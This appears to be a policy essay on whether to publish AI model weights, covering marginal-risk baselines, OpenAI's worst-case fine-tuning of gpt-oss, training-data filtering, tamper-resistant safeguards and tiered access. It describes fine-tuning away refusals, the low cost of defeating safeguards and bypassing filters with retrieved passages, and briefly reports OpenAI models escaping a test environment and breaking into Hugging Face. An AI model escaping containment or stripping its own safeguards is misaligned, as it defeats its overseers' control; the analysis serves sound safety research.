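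This weakens the argument that keeping weights private keeps a model away from criminals. Publishing weights still makes a difference, because a provider can close a resold account it discovers but can't cut off an attacker who has downloaded the model. A ban on open weights would have helped only against attackers who couldn't switch to resold accounts, while better security would have helped whether or not they could switch.

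### The case for publishing weights

Publishing a model lets many more people look for its faults, which Bengio and colleagues say makes finding them more likely but not certain. Casper and colleagues mention that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier, which otherwise only a developer's staff or chosen partners could have done.

Open weights can help defenders too. Hugging Face could analyse the attack on its systems because it had a model that no provider could block. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, doubts that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, since attackers need to find only one of the weaknesses that defenders have to cover. Early polling of experts suggests that attackers may have the advantage, at least in the short term. But criminals also have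 resold accounts for closed models, so restricting open weights could take a tool away from law-abiding defenders while many attackers would still have access to models.

The remaining arguments concern who benefits from AI and who controls it. Most countries and nearly all universities can't afford to train a leading model. If the weights are published, they can adapt someone else's model to a neglected language or study it without asking a foreign company. If only a few companies had advanced models, they could decide who uses them and on what terms. Casper and colleagues also take this risk seriously, writing that some models might be dangerous with open weights, while others might concentrate too much power if they stayed closed.

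Toh and Jain list Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face as supporters of open weights, and Anthropic and OpenAI as companies that favour closed frontier models. These positions fit the companies' businesses fairly well, since Nvidia sells chips to companies on both sides, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their models. OpenAI has also published weights, though not those of its best models.

Toh and Jain oppose publishing the weights of any frontier model, but they want less capable models to be as open as possible. Özcan and colleagues would allow publication only if there is credible evidence that the developer can manage the risks.

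In 2024, the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the risks and act if they grew. That conclusion was based on the models and evidence of 2024, so it can't settle whether a model from December 2026 is safe to publish.

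The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, says the benefits of publishing a model's weights may outweigh the added risk if the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. It also says developers should test models for danger before publishing their weights, including what a model could do after someone has fine-tuned it and removed its protections. The report doesn't recommend a particular policy.

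Almost everyone in this debate accepts that copies of a released model are permanent and that researchers benefit from having them. It is harder to judge how much danger a particular model would add.

### How the baseline changes the verdict

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. If a new model only repeats what anyone can find with a search engine, its marginal risk is close to zero, even if its answers look alarming.

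The result depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose volunteers using a proposed open-weight model score 55 out of 100, an invented number, on a harmless exercise that resembles one step of a dangerous project.

| What the volunteers could use instead | Score | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| A search engine | 20 | 35 points |
| The leading closed model with its safeguards working | 25 | 30 points |
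| The best open-weight model already published | 50 | 5 points |
| The leading closed model after someone has defeated its safeguards | 70 | Nothing |

The developer could truthfully describe the added ability as large, small or zero, depending on the comparison. The right one is with what a real attacker could get without the new model. If safeguards on closed models usually fail, or criminals can easily buy access without safeguards, the last row is the fair comparison. If the safeguards stop most people, the new model gives those people 30 points of added ability.

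The last row also makes almost every release look safe, because the best open-weight models have usually trailed the best closed ones by some months. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reserves the most intensive testing, outside audits and monitoring for releases that surpass the best closed models. Few releases would qualify, even if open-weight models became much more dangerous from one year to the next.

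Using the best published model as the baseline has a different problem, which is that small increases add up. If six developers in turn each publish a model that scores five points higher than the last, each can say that its own release adds little, but the best open-weight score rises from 50 to 80. Bengio and colleagues warn about this kind of accumulation. A fixed limit would prevent it. If governments or developers decided that nobody should publish a model that scores above 65, the fourth release would be over the limit, although it scored only five points higher than the third.

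The risk of releasing a model also depends on who the attacker is. A government laboratory with experienced biologists may gain nothing from a model that would greatly help a beginner. Zhang found that risk assessments often don't state what they assume about the attacker, which makes their results hard to compare. A skilled attacker can also help unskilled ones by removing a model's safeguards once and sharing the modified model.

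A comparison on release day can also go out of date. People may fine-tune the model or connect it to new tools, and the developer can't withdraw it if those changes make it more dangerous. So the test has to include at least the changes an attacker could make soon after release.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran such a test before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, trying to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed a technically skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

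The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without making it less capable on general tests. It then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on hacking exercises. OpenAI did not release either version.

The team wanted to know whether the model would reach OpenAI's "High" level, which in biology means giving beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below that level, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Most of the tests used harmless tasks that require similar skills.

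| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra training | Large gains on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | A slight gain on professional-level exercises, within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one of the company's tests, worse on the others | No better on any test |
| Compared with open-weight models | Generally the best, often by a small margin | Not compared |
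| Compared with human experts | Better on some written questions, worse at finding faults in laboratory procedures | No human comparison; every model scored 0% on simulated networks without hints |

In separate tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded that the model had not reached the High level in either field. OpenAI then published the weights.

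OpenAI's choice of baseline made the release look safer in one way. The team used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse biology questions, to represent what an attacker might get by defeating o3's safeguards. This is the last row of the invented example. gpt-oss may have added more when compared with what most people could get from o3 in practice.

The researchers' decision to fine-tune only their own model had the opposite effect. They compared a worst-case version of gpt-oss with its open-weight rivals as released. If they had fine-tuned the rivals the same way, the rivals would probably have scored higher, and gpt-oss would have added less.

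The cybersecurity result is now the less reassuring one. Wallace and colleagues found that the model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Models have since become much better at long tasks. Less than a year after the test, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Developers who want to publish a 2026 model can't rely on the result for gpt-oss.

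Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that a real attacker might use better tools or more data, and that some of their measurements are noisy. They recommend considering a model's absolute danger as well as its marginal risk. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, but it published the test. Casper and colleagues found that, of the ten organisations with the most-downloaded language models of 2025, only OpenAI had reported testing its model against malicious fine-tuning before release.

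In February 2026, the machine learning professor David Krueger told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang). The same month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help a moderately funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could still add safeguards to Opus later, which it could not do if it had published the weights.

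### Removing dangerous material from the training data

A developer can try to prevent a model from ever learning dangerous information. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the full collection of text and others on a version without documents about potentially dangerous biology.

The team listed suspicious terms and flagged any document containing two or more of them. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, which was about 8% of the main training documents. A milder version used a small AI model to recheck some of the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

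The researchers measured what the models knew with harmless four-choice questions on related biology. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer would score 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. So they removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also tried a format that didn't show the choices. In that format, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Filtering didn't noticeably reduce their general knowledge.

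The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing biology by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still resisted, withstanding more than ten times as much training as earlier protections had. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its processing of dangerous topics.

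However, the protection has a large gap, because the filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when the researchers put one in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a helpful passage. An attacker could therefore get around the filtering by connecting the model to a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can find the right passage may not gain much from having a model read it.

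Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. A model may need thousands of technical documents to learn virology, but it can be rude or agree to a bad request without any special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss experiments in which filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models safer. In cybersecurity, defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers, so a filter could easily make a model worse at both defence and attack.

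OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, roughly halving the amount of some biology material. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model without that reduction, and found no substantial difference in biology. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because gpt-oss could still learn from the remaining material. O'Brien and colleagues worked with much smaller models that couldn't hold a conversation, so their results may not hold for a model the size of Kimi K3.

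Ten thousand steps isn't much work for an attacker either. Each attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. At the $2 to $3.50 an hour that specialist companies charge for the slightly older H100, each attack would cost about $70 to $120. Good training material may be a bigger obstacle. The biology texts came from WMDP, a group of research datasets and tests on several subjects, which cost more than $200,000 in total to produce. Attackers with access to expertise might manage with less.

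Researchers can use the released models to compare one that never learned a subject with one that learned it and was then trained to suppress it. This is hard to do with a commercial model whose training data is secret.

### Tamper-resistant safeguards in 2026

Retraining a large model on filtered data is expensive, so many researchers are trying to protect finished models. A tamper-resistant safeguard keeps working after someone has tried to remove it by fine-tuning the model or otherwise changing its weights.

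Developers of these methods often report that their safeguards withstand training on thousands of harmful examples. Other researchers who attack the same safeguards usually find them much weaker. According to Casper and colleagues, the best survive only several hundred fine-tuning steps in such tests, and those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge or fluency. An attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to run thousands of steps.

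A defence can stop one kind of attack and fail against another, so a developer may choose the test on which its model looks best. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a common benchmark, which should make developers' claims easier to compare. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why defences erode when an attacker keeps training the model. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) aims to strengthen defences by exposing models to larger attacks during training.

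For now, the realistic aim is to make harmful changes slower and more expensive. That could stop someone with little patience or money, but probably not a well-funded group. Anyone who succeeds can share the altered weights with everyone else.

Casper and colleagues looked for such protections in the reports on the ten widely downloaded language models. Six reports mentioned selecting training data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training. Some developers may have done more than they reported. The review covered documents available by October 2025, but anyone judging a newer release can look for the same information.

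### Staged and tiered access

A developer can release a model in stages. It might start with auditors, continue with selected customers, open an API to everyone, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming has happened. It can stop or go back at any point before publishing the weights. A period with a fine-tuning API is particularly useful because the developer can see what people try to train the model to do.

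Even a long staged release is weak against a patient attacker, who has every reason to behave well while the developer is watching and wait for the weights. The early stages are therefore better for finding accidents and unexpected uses than for learning what a determined criminal would do. Releasing the weights is still irreversible, and later tools may make a previously harmless model more dangerous. None of the ten reports that Casper and colleagues examined mentioned a staged release.

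As a technical compromise, a developer can also give users most of a model and keep the rest on its own server, so that nobody can run the model without that server. But the two parts have to exchange messages for every token, which makes the model slow, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part if it is small. Another method lets users run an encrypted model only with the developer's cooperation. It is practical for models with tens of millions of parameters, but even the smaller Apertus model has 8 billion.

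Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access, with rules that depend on how dangerous a model is. Models for learning would have limited abilities and open weights, and people could use them anonymously. Models for research and development would require registration and monitoring as their abilities increased, and only some would have open weights. Frontier models would be available only to approved organisations, through systems that record their use. A model would belong to the highest tier indicated by any one of its abilities, independence, field or purpose, so a developer couldn't place a frontier model in the lowest tier by labelling it a science tutor.

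Under these rules, the team studying flattery could still download a small model, but it would have to apply for access to check its findings on a frontier model. Toh and Jain say auditors and researchers who test for weaknesses must have access, but evaluators who now get less than a week may wonder how much they would be given. Someone would also have to decide which organisations to approve, and a small university in a poor country could easily lose out to a large company with a legal department.

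Toh and Jain consider three groups that could assign the tiers. Developers could do it quickly, but nobody would check them. Regulators have more authority but tend to be slow. Toh and Jain prefer independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, with a common international standard.

Such a system would need wide international support. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably belong in Toh and Jain's top tier, and its weights are already public. A national authority could tell companies in its country to stop hosting the model, but it couldn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.
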